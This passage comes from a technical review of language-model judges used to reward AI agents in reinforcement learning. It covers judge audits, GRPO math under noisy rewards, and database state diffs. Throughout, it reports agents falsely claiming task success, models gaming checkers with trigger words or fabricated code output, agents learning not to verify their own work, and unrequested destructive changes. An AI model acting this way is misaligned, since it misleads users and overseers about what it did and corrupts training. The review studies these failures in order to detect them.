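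On AppWorld the classifiers reached 0.95, apparently on the same contrast between false successes and honest failures. They predict whether an agent that has failed will admit it, which doesn't help determine whether it failed. Advani recommends using the classifiers to select runs for human review, and half the runs they flag at the 10% setting are false alarms. They would make a poor reward because an agent could learn to avoid the words they rely on without doing the task.

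### From web agents in 2025 to computer use in 2026

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents working in a web browser. The experts used the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and could consult the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on 89.3% of the outcomes.

The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it would have rewarded were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but they missed many real successes. The judges' precision depended heavily on the tasks. GPT-4o's was 94.6% on simple office tasks in WorkArena but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where the agent has to interpret images.

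Several of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe resemble Advani's false successes. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it, although the agent never said so. Giving the judge more evidence from the page didn't reliably improve precision. GPT-4o mini's precision was 60.7% without any view of the final page, 64.5% with a screenshot, and 62.1% with both a screenshot and the text description.

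By 2026 the best judges were considerably better. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs from the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges read the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole run, but saw only the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. It correctly labelled 91.1% of the successes and 88.9% of the failures, which implies a precision of about 86%. On the same runs, GPT-4o correctly labelled 96.8% of the successes but only 69.0% of the failures, for a precision of about 70%.

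Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs still outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all mistakes. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, most of which the labellers had disagreed on, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 69.7%. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored about the same, because 70% of those runs were failures.

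Sun and colleagues also varied what the judges could see. Showing them the last three screenshots instead of the last five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges are lenient because they rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. But removing the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so much of the text's value came from the record of what the agent did, which is legitimate evidence.

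Human labels can be wrong, which limits what these figures can prove. The OSReward labellers worked from the trajectory, so a document that looked saved but wasn't could fool both them and the judge, and the judge's wrong verdict would count as correct. Sun and colleagues instead compared judges with the checking programs of existing benchmarks. The best judges approached 90% agreement on mobile tasks, but on desktop tasks they disagreed with about a quarter of the programs' verdicts. The programs make mistakes too, so not every disagreement is the judge's error.

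### A judge and a human expert on the same record

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CUAStepBench, a set of 278 labelled runs across 177 applications. They kept runs on which their own judging system was confident of neither success nor failure. They then gave the instructions, screenshots and actions that a judge receives to an expert who hadn't worked on the labels.

| | Precision | Recall |
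|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2% | 63.4% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% |

The expert's results imply that about 145 of the runs were real successes. On that estimate, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have rewarded about 15 failed runs and rejected about 43 successes, while the expert would have rewarded about 30 failed runs and rejected about 23 successes. On hard cases, a strong model can therefore make fewer false positives than a person who reads the same record, though it rejects more real successes. Codex may have had a small advantage because Wan and colleagues had used the same set-up to audit their labels, and they changed 12 of the 51 labels it flagged after two annotators reviewed them.

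One in five of the runs that the expert passed had failed, according to the final labels. Wan and colleagues chose runs whose screenshots don't clearly show the outcome, so some of these errors may come from missing evidence.

These results show that judges can exceed 70% precision. They also make it risky to generalise from Advani's judges, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the newer audits cover work on screens, not customer-service tools backed by a database, so they don't establish how well a current judge would detect the false successes Advani studied.

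### Better judging without access to the state

Some researchers have tried to make judges less lenient while still letting them read only the trajectory. The most obvious way is to choose the evidence more carefully. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, which lists a task's key requirements, selects the screenshots relevant to them, and bases its verdict on these and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's final reply, which Xue and colleagues found prone to false statements. Its verdicts agreed with human labels about 85% of the time.

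An experiment by Wan and colleagues helps explain why selecting screenshots can help. They gave a judge with 8 billion parameters 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always included that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't cause a similar decline in overall performance, so the competing content, rather than the length of the input, seems to have distracted the judge and led it to misread the evidence.

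On AgentRewardBench, selective judges exceeded the previous best precision, but often by rejecting more runs. WebJudge with o4-mini had 82.0% precision but recognised only 47.8% of the successful runs (its recall). SeekJudge-9B, which queries screenshots one at a time, was more balanced, with 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. Wan and colleagues set its passing threshold partly with labels from the same benchmark, but a version that kept the test runs separate performed almost as well.

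Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, attribute judges' leniency to "agreement bias", a tendency of models to favour whatever information is in their input, even inventing reasons why a flawed run is correct. In their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, the model first reads only the task and any context needed to understand it, such as the opening screenshot, and writes down what success would require. It then reads the record of the run and judges it against that description.

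The test covered more than 1,200 runs and used the benchmarks' own checks as the true outcomes. On VisualWebArena, the method raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 caught from 54% to 77%, but lowered the share of successes it recognised from 89% to 75%. Across all seven models tested there, the share of failures caught rose by 8 to 23 percentage points, the share of successes recognised fell by 3 to 14 points, and accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points. Taking a majority vote over several answers didn't improve the detection of failures.

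Rewards improved less than the gain in detection suggests. Given that 43% of the runs on VisualWebArena succeeded, Gemini 2.5's precision, the share of rewarded runs that had succeeded, rose from about 59% to 71%. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks where only 22% of runs succeeded, the method raised the share of failures caught from 59% to 80% and precision from about 40% to 56%, so more than two in five rewards would still go to failed runs. Some of the newly rejected successes were questionable. In one, an agent told to buy the cheapest product bought the first search result without comparing prices and happened to pass the benchmark's check. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the models' limited ability to interpret images.

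A developer with some labelled runs can also use them to improve the judge's instructions. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, started from a general rubric and had a model revise it repeatedly after seeing which runs the judge had got wrong. The final rubric for tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, has five criteria, including error-free use of tools and confirmation that the agent fulfilled the request. The 7-billion-parameter judge then applied the rubric to new runs without access to the environment.

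Of 52 failed test runs, the judge passed nine with the general rubric and six with the revised one. This is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half, and it rests on three runs. In one of the three, the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded even though the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount. Overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly. Under both rubrics the judge passed only two of the ten real successes, so six of the eight runs it passed with the revised rubric were failures. The revised rubric may direct a judge to evidence it would otherwise miss, but this test is too small and the judge too weak to show how much the rubric helps.

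Training the judge had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B from an open model on about 97,000 examples, drawn from runs on which several strong judges agreed. The share of failures it caught in OSReward rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of successes it recognised fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. On the difficult subset, it caught 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%. Judging the whole benchmark costs about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B and roughly $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. Training can therefore correct some of the leniency. But the training labels came from judges that read trajectories, so any mistake they all made for lack of evidence would become part of the training set.

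### When the agent trains against the judge

All these audits use runs from agents that had not yet been rewarded by the judge being audited. If the judge accepts a false claim that appears in a few runs, reinforcement learning can make that claim more common, so the share of undeserved rewards can rise even though the judge stays the same. The audits can't measure this rise because they use a fixed set of runs.

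An audit against known outcomes cannot reliably show which judge will stay more accurate during training. Running on the same small open model, CUAJudge and OS-Themis had almost equal precision on CUAStepBench, 72.0% and 71.3%. Wan and colleagues also trained agents against each judge and tracked the share of training runs that passed. Under CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by only 5.1 points according to rule-based checks of the same runs. Under OS-Themis, the two rates rose by 7.9 and 5.0 points.

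## What wrong rewards do to learning

GRPO reinforces whatever the rewarded runs have in common, but a judge's precision before training doesn't show what the wrongly rewarded runs share.

### From error rates to advantages

Let *t* be the judge's recall (true-positive rate) and *a* its false-positive rate, the probability that it rewards a failed run. With rewards of 1 and 0, a success earns *t* on average and a failure earns *a*, so the expected gap is *t* − *a*. The judge in the earlier table of 100 runs passed 36 of 40 successes and 12 of 60 failures, so *t* = 0.9, *a* = 0.2 and the gap is 0.7. The gap is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are independent of the outcome.

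GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation. If a share *s* of the runs succeed, the judge passes a share *q* = *st* + (1 − *s*)*a*, and the standard deviation is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting gap in advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{success}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{t - a}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

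For the judge in the table, this comes to 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect judge of the same runs.

Rad and colleagues also model how the probability of failure, *p*, changes over many updates, where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-a}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Failures become rarer if *t* is greater than *a* and more common if *t* is smaller. If the two are equal, training doesn't systematically change how often failures occur. In this model, random errors only slow learning, and the agent eventually becomes as accurate as it would with correct rewards.

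Real training stops before it reaches the eventual result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites Rad and colleagues' own coding experiments, in which a model scored 20.8 after training with correct rewards. When the gap was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

### Two groups of sixteen runs

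Suppose the airline agent attempts the rescheduling task 16 times. Four runs move the booking, three falsely claim to have moved it, and nine admit failure. The judge accepts all seven claims of success, so the average reward is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.50.

In a second group, the task is too hard for the agent, so no run succeeds. In three of the runs the agent claims success anyway, and the judge accepts those claims.

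| Group | Runs | Advantage from this judge | Advantage from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 real successes | +1.13 | +1.73 |
| First | 3 false successes | +1.13 | −0.58 |
| First | 9 honest failures | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| Second | 3 false successes | +2.08 | 0 |
| Second | 13 honest failures | −0.48 | 0 |

In the first group, training still makes the real successes more likely, but it reinforces each false success just as strongly. In the second group, correct rewards would all be zero and the agent would learn nothing, but with this judge's rewards, the whole update trains the agent to claim success rather than admit failure.

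Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to false successes because their groups contain few or no real successes to compete with them. Normalisation makes this worse by enlarging rare rewards, so a false success that is the only rewarded run among 16 gets a normalised reward of +3.87.

Groups with no correct answer can be very common early in training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), a small model given one particular prompt solved only 0.08% of its maths problems. Hou calculates that 99.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. With a correct reward, the model would learn nothing from those groups, but a judge that passed each wrong answer with a probability of 10% would reward at least one wrong answer in 57% of them.

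*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) calls the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a "difficulty bias". Without this division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the false successes would have an advantage of +0.56 in the first group and +0.81 in the second. The difference between the groups is smaller, but the agent still learns from the hard task to make false claims.

### Random and systematic errors

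In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer was correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the question or answer. If every failed run has the same chance of a reward, the false rewards are spread across different kinds of run and their effects cancel on average. If the judge regularly accepts confident claims, the false rewards keep going to the same kind of run and their effects add up.

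The gap *t* − *a* can hide this because *a* is an average over all failures. In the first group, the judge rewards all four successes and three of the 12 failures, so the gap is 0.75. But it rewards every false claim of success, so the gap between real and falsely claimed successes is zero. As the agent replaces honest failures with false claims, *a* rises towards 1 and the overall gap shrinks towards zero, although the judge hasn't changed.

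Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO and added errors to the checker's verdicts. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with correct rewards.

Random errors at moderate rates and systematic false negatives, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

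Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 updates, so almost every answer earned a reward and accuracy stopped improving. In another test, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

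The two words had such different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. It added "Certainly" to working that was otherwise mostly sound, but when it used "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, much as an agent might report a booking change that never happened.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under correct rewards:

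$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^{*}$$

Here *S* is the set of answers with the trigger, and *A*<sub>i</sub><sup>*</sup> is the correct advantage of answer *i*. Triggers that were common at the start tended to cause a plateau if *C* was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative *C* usually disappeared.

In the first group of booking runs, the conditional advantage of claiming success is about +0.74, because four of the seven claims are true. If the arithmetic results also hold for booking tasks, an agent trained on such tasks would keep its existing skills but stop improving. In the second group, *C* is zero, so real success does not push training in either direction.

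A checker with a lower initial error rate can still produce less accurate models. When the checker accepted near misses only above or only below the correct answer, it made fewer false positives at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

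But models don't exploit every systematic error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for Python programs accepted some wrong solutions. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems didn't suffer, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 updates. They conclude that the damage depends on whether the model can find and repeat the behaviour that triggers the error.

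### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows *t* and *a*, a simple formula can correct the rewards on average. Let *r* be the true outcome, 1 or 0, and *r̃* the judge's reward. The average of *r̃* for a given outcome is *a* + (*t* − *a*)*r*, and solving for *r* gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{t - a}$$

With *t* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.2, a run the judge passes gets a reward of about 1.14, and a run it rejects gets about −0.29. The average reward is then exactly 1 for runs that really succeeded and 0 for runs that really failed.

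The correction requires *t* to be greater than *a*, and the developer must estimate both from runs with known outcomes. It also assumes the rates stay the same as the agent changes and that errors depend only on whether the run succeeded. A judge that accepts confident claims violates the last assumption. In the first group, the formula would give false successes the same corrected reward as real ones.

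Under GRPO, the correction has no effect if *t* and *a* are constant within the group. It shifts every reward by the same amount and multiplies it by the same positive number. Subtracting the average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier:

$$\frac{\hat r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat r)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat r)} = \frac{(\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r))/(t-a)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r)/(t-a)} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r)}$$

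The small constant δ makes a negligible difference. In the first group, the corrected rewards are 1 and −1/3. They average 0.25 across the group, which is the true success rate, but the advantages are still +1.13 and −0.88. Estimating the rates separately for each task wouldn't help either, because all the runs in a group share a task.

Hou also argues that the normalisation cancels the main effect of random errors, since random flips shift and scale the expected reward. But GRPO normalises the actual ones and zeros, and their standard deviation doesn't shrink along with the gap in expected reward between successful and failed runs. If half the runs succeed and the judge flips 10% of verdicts, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 while the average gap in advantages falls from 2 to 1.6.

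Some researchers avoid the cancellation by applying a correction after the normalisation. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on maths problems with this approach. They also cite a test in which the reference answers were a model's own typical mistakes, and a correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

### A correction in computer-use training

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the correction to agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. They trained with GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which doesn't compare runs within a group, so the correction doesn't cancel in the same way.

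Sumyk and Kosovan's judge, the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They measured its error rates on a third of their generated tasks and trained on the rest. Their figures for Linux imply that the judge passed 48% of real successes and 25% of real failures, a gap of only 23 percentage points. The corrected reward was therefore about 3.3 for a run the judge passed and −1.1 for one it failed.

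The table gives success rates on three benchmarks, one for each operating system. OSWorld is the one for Linux.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
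| One agent per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the raw rewards from this weak judge raised success on OSWorld by 13.5 points when the agent trained for Linux alone. This fits the prediction that an agent can learn whenever *t* is greater than *a*. The correction helped in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 8.5 points.

It is less clear why the correction helped. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, shifting and scaling the reward doesn't matter to methods like PPO, though it can affect training stability. For an agent trained on a single system, the correction is one fixed shift and scale, yet those agents gained the most. On Linux, it makes the reward gap between passed and failed runs about 4.4 times as large, so it may have acted like a higher learning rate. Egashira and colleagues interpret a similar correction for maths training this way. The table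 has only one figure per setup, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### When every run gets the same score

A judge can also be so lenient that the agent learns nothing from its rewards. If 12 of 16 runs succeed and the judge also passes the four failures, all 16 runs get the same reward and every advantage is zero. Correct rewards would have given each failure an advantage of −1.73.

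Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a version of this for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of the result. They trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then used to solve coding and maths problems. Half the reward depended on whether the solution was correct. The other half was the judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the second model's chance of success. If the judge gives every run in a group the same score *c*, the expected reward of run *i* is

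$$\mathbb{E}[R_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,p_0$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the second model's chance of success with that run's reasoning and *p*<sub>0</sub> its chance without any. Since *c* and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the same throughout the group, the reward ranks the runs by *p*<sub>i</sub> alone and the judge adds nothing to the ranking.

This nearly happened when Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with a detailed rubric, gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. Training with its scores led to an average of 51.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% from training on test results alone. A scoring model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions raised the average to 54.9%.

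### Evidence that imperfect rewards are good enough

Several experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of error in the rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the reward. In their main experiment, each group of 16 attempts had a fixed probability of having all its test results inverted. After training with correct rewards, the model passed an average of 89.0% of the tests on 90 other problems.

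With 5% to 20% of groups inverted, the average was within one percentage point of that figure. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell sharply once 40% of groups were inverted, with the best score during training 8.3 points lower than with correct rewards. At 50%, it was 30.1 points lower.

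Inverting all the rewards in a group is a mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, but the next groups usually have correct rewards, which push the model back. If a share *p* of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, so at 20% the model still gets 60% of the correct signal. A judge that rewards three false successes alongside four real ones makes a different kind of error, because it changes the order of runs within the group.

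Plesner and colleagues also inverted the results of individual attempts, which comes closer to that case. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 points for GLM4 9B, based on one or two training runs each. Inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered it by at most 0.9 points. They also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but in their design swapping the two rates leaves the learning signal essentially the same, so the test can't be used to tell which kind of error is worse.

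Hou found similar tolerance in a model with one billion parameters, trained on grade-school maths. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4% with correct rewards, and to 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs with 10% of verdicts flipped. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate set of problems. (The "asymmetric" costs in Hou's title refer to using the same faulty checker for training and for choosing among finished answers, where it did more harm.)

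Hou also tested a systematic error by rewarding every answer in the required format, whether or not it was correct. The model used the format 97% of the time but reached only 26.0% and 22.5% accuracy. An agent judge that rewards a well-written closing message would make much the same mistake.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by separating the types of error. They still find that models can tolerate only so many random errors. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so researchers may be overestimating how much error other models can tolerate.

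### Do agent judges make this kind of error?

Some of the judges' errors are random, such as verdicts that flip when a judge scores the same trajectory again. The experiments with random flips are a reasonable guide to the effect of these errors. But many of the errors found in audits are systematic, such as accepting a confident closing message. The experiments don't cover these, and Plesner and colleagues explicitly exclude persistent blind spots from their conclusions.

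Missing evidence can cause errors that are effectively random or errors that the agent can influence. If a database occasionally loses a change to a booking after the tool returns "ok", the agent can't influence which runs earn a false reward, so the errors act much like random noise. But if the agent can look up the booking afterwards, doing so would reveal the failure and lose it the reward, so training would teach it not to check its work.

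The noise experiments also start with models that already solve about 20% of the arithmetic tasks or pass 49% of the Python tests. An agent that starts near 2%, as AgentEvolver's smaller model did on AppWorld, would produce many more groups in which every reward is false.

In an experiment closer to agent judging, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test, without running it. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and fell to 65.2% by the end, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two judges may differ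 in more than their error rates. Still, the smaller judge lowered the score far more than 30% random inversion did, which counts against the claim in the paper's title that an imperfect verifier is good enough.

Gupta and Joshi write that researchers have not yet studied the verification of agents' work in training. Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment is an exception, but it didn't track how the judge's errors changed as the agent learned.

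Checking the true outcome some of the time can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker for one update in ten was usually enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the correct checker on every second update. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, but now with correct answers.

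## How state diffs and rule-based checks become evidence for a judge

Judges reward false claims of success partly because the agent writes much of what they read. An environment's database is a better source of evidence, because the agent can change it only by acting. A program can compare the database before and after the run and give the judge the differences.

### From two copies of a database to a verdict

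Agent World Model (AWM), the set of 1,000 artificial environments that Wang and colleagues built, uses this method to produce training rewards. Each run gets its own copy of the environment, including a single-file SQLite database, so all runs of a task start from the same records and can't interfere with one another. When the agent finishes, a task-specific function runs SQL queries on both the initial and final databases and returns the results.

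Before training starts, GPT-5 writes this function from the task, a full listing of the initial database, and instructions to collect information that will help another model judge the run. The function may read the databases but not change them. GPT-5 also writes two short texts that explain which results would indicate success and which would indicate failure.

In an imitation of Spotify, for example, the agent has to find the song "Blinding Lights" and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The function looks up the playlist in both databases and returns the number of tracks before and after the run, a list of the new tracks, and a true-or-false field for whether "Blinding Lights" is one of them. Snowflake's *Agent World Model (AWM)* (2026), a blog post from the company that employs several of the researchers, divides such results into changed records, expected outcomes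 and diagnostic information. The new tracks are the changed records, and the true-or-false field shows whether the expected outcome occurred. The diagnostics include whether the playlist and the song exist, which helps the judge recognise a broken environment.

The judge, also GPT-5, reads the trajectory, the function's code and results, and the two texts, then chooses one of four verdicts. A separate program checks the format of each tool call during the run.

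| Outcome | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The trajectory shows success and the database confirms it | 1.0 |
| Partially completed | The agent made some progress, or the database shows unfinished work | 0.1 |
| Agent error | The agent made a mistake, such as using invalid arguments | 0 |
| Environment error | The server failed or couldn't process a valid call | 0 |
| Malformed tool call | The agent broke the format rules, for example by calling a tool that doesn't exist | −1 |

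A malformed call ends the run at once, so the judge never has to read it.

The judge's instructions classify a mismatch with the database as partial completion if no other verdict fits, so a false success could earn a reward of 0.1. If all the other runs in its group earn 0, GRPO gives it the same advantage as it would for a full reward. Runs that end in an environment error earn 0, which lowers the advantage of a run that a server fault interrupted, even if the agent did nothing wrong. About 4% of training runs ended in an environment error.

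Some tasks don't change the database. In one of the published cases, the agent has to summarise the bids on an auction item, so a diff of the two copies would be empty. The function instead calculates the correct figures from the database, and the judge compares them with the agent's answer.

The instructions also tell the judge not to rely completely on the function's results, which may be missing or wrong. This warning is reasonable because a language model wrote both the environments and the functions. It lets the judge accept a correct run that a rigid check would fail, such as one that didn't need to change the database. But the judge can also wrongly discount a correct result, so it can still misread the evidence even with access to the state.

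### A session added to the wrong event

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which every tool call that changed the database succeeded, but the agent failed the task. The agent had to add a session to an existing event. A problem with a tool call misled it into creating a duplicate event, and it added the session to the duplicate. The table illustrates the case with invented names and numbers.

| Record | Before the run | After the run |
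|---|---|---|
| Event 12, "Spring Conference" | 3 sessions | 3 sessions |
| Event 47, "Spring Conference" | Doesn't exist | 1 session |
| Session 208, "Opening Talk" | Doesn't exist | Belongs to event 47 |

The agent can truthfully report that it added "Opening Talk" to "Spring Conference", and the tool's output supports the claim. But the diff shows that event 12, the one the user meant, still has the same three sessions.

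The snapshot from before the run is essential here. A check that searched only the final database for a session called "Opening Talk" in an event called "Spring Conference" would pass this run. The initial database contains only one event with that name, so it shows which event number the function has to follow.

A judge that reads only the trajectory might also catch the error. The trajectory includes the call that created event 47, so if the agent had looked up event 12 earlier, the judge could compare the two numbers. Without that lookup, the judge might have no sign that event 12 existed. Wang and colleagues write that a judge without the function's results could be fooled, but they don't report testing one on this run. The case illustrates how a diff helps, but not how often a judge needs one.

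### Changes that nobody asked for

The Spotify function checks only the playlist named in the task. If the agent saved the song correctly but also deleted another playlist, the function's output would be the same as if it hadn't. If the agent removed a song from "Driving Vibes" while adding the new one, the list of new tracks wouldn't show the removal. The judge would have to infer it from the playlist gaining a song without getting longer.

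Detecting such damage requires a comparison of the records that should have stayed the same. The following pseudocode lists every change, then picks out the goals the agent missed and the changes it had no permission to make:

```
def state_diff(before, after, goals, protected, allowed):
    changes = []
    for table in tables(before) | tables(after):
        for key in keys(before, table) | keys(after, table):
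            old = get(before, table, key)     # None if the record is new
            new = get(after, table, key)      # None if the record is gone
            for field in fields(old) | fields(new):
                if value(old, field) != value(new, field):
                    changes.append((table, key, field,
                                    value(old, field), value(new, field)))

    unmet    = [g for g in goals if not g(before, after)]
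    unwanted = [c for c in changes if protected(c) and not allowed(c)]
    return changes, unmet, unwanted
```

For the airline customer, the goal is that reservation K7M2 has a seat on Saturday morning's flight. All reservations and payments are protected, except for K7M2's new flight number and date and the correct fee. If moving the outbound flight also cancels the return flight, the list of unmet goals is empty, but the list of unwanted changes contains the return flight with its old and new status. The judge would see the cancellation even if no tool had reported it.

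A full comparison would take little compute in AWM, where the average database starts with 129 records in 18.5 tables. In a live airline system, other customers would change their bookings during the run and the system would update counters and timestamps, so the developer would need an isolated copy of the system or a much longer list of allowed changes.

The test for allowed changes also has to check the new value. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, includes a purchase for which a customer should have received 155 loyalty points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the checks on its tool calls, their order and its reply, which correctly reported the 155 points. But the checkout ran twice, leaving the customer with 310 points, and only the check on the final balance failed. A rule that allowed any change to the balance, or a goal of at least 155 points, would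 have missed the error.

### Letting a program overrule the judge

AWM's judge can overrule the function's findings. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a program set the reward to zero before the judge evaluates the run. The paper uses this method, called State-Verified Reinforcement Learning, to train a tutoring agent with 16 tools for managing a student's files, notes and reminders, a log of learning events, and a profile of what the student has mastered.

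In one example, a student asks for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout for checking their own understanding. The agent saves an accurate handout, and the judge gives it full marks. But the agent also logs a learning event, which causes the software to update the student's profile even though the student hasn't submitted any work. This kind of error was common before training. A judge approved the content of 169 of 180 runs, but 77 of those 169 failed the checks on the stored records or the procedure.

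Whether the agent should log an event depends on the request, the initial state and what the agent has done so far. Logging is necessary when a student submits new work, wrong when the agent is only explaining something, and a duplicate when the log already contains the attempt, so banning it wouldn't solve the problem.

Wang, Su and colleagues give each task a contract, which the agent can't see. The contract specifies the results the agent must produce, rules about the order of its actions, and the records it mustn't change. It doesn't prescribe a fixed series of tool calls, so the agent can succeed in different ways. The environment takes a snapshot before the run, after every tool call and at the end. These snapshots can reveal that the agent overwrote a protected file and later restored it, which a comparison of only the first and last states would miss.

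A program uses the contract, the snapshots and the log of tool calls to calculate three values:

- *T* is the share of required results that the agent achieved, such as saving a file or changing a preference.
- *P* is the share of procedural rules that it followed, such as asking how much time the student has before saving a study plan.
- *C* is 1 if the agent committed any critical violation and 0 if it didn't.

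Five kinds of change count as critical: editing a protected file, changing notes or reminders without authorisation, logging an unrequested event or a duplicate attempt, changing the student's recorded mastery without evidence, and editing other parts of the profile without authorisation. The software updates some profile fields itself after a valid event, so the program reruns the software's rules to separate those updates from the agent's edits.

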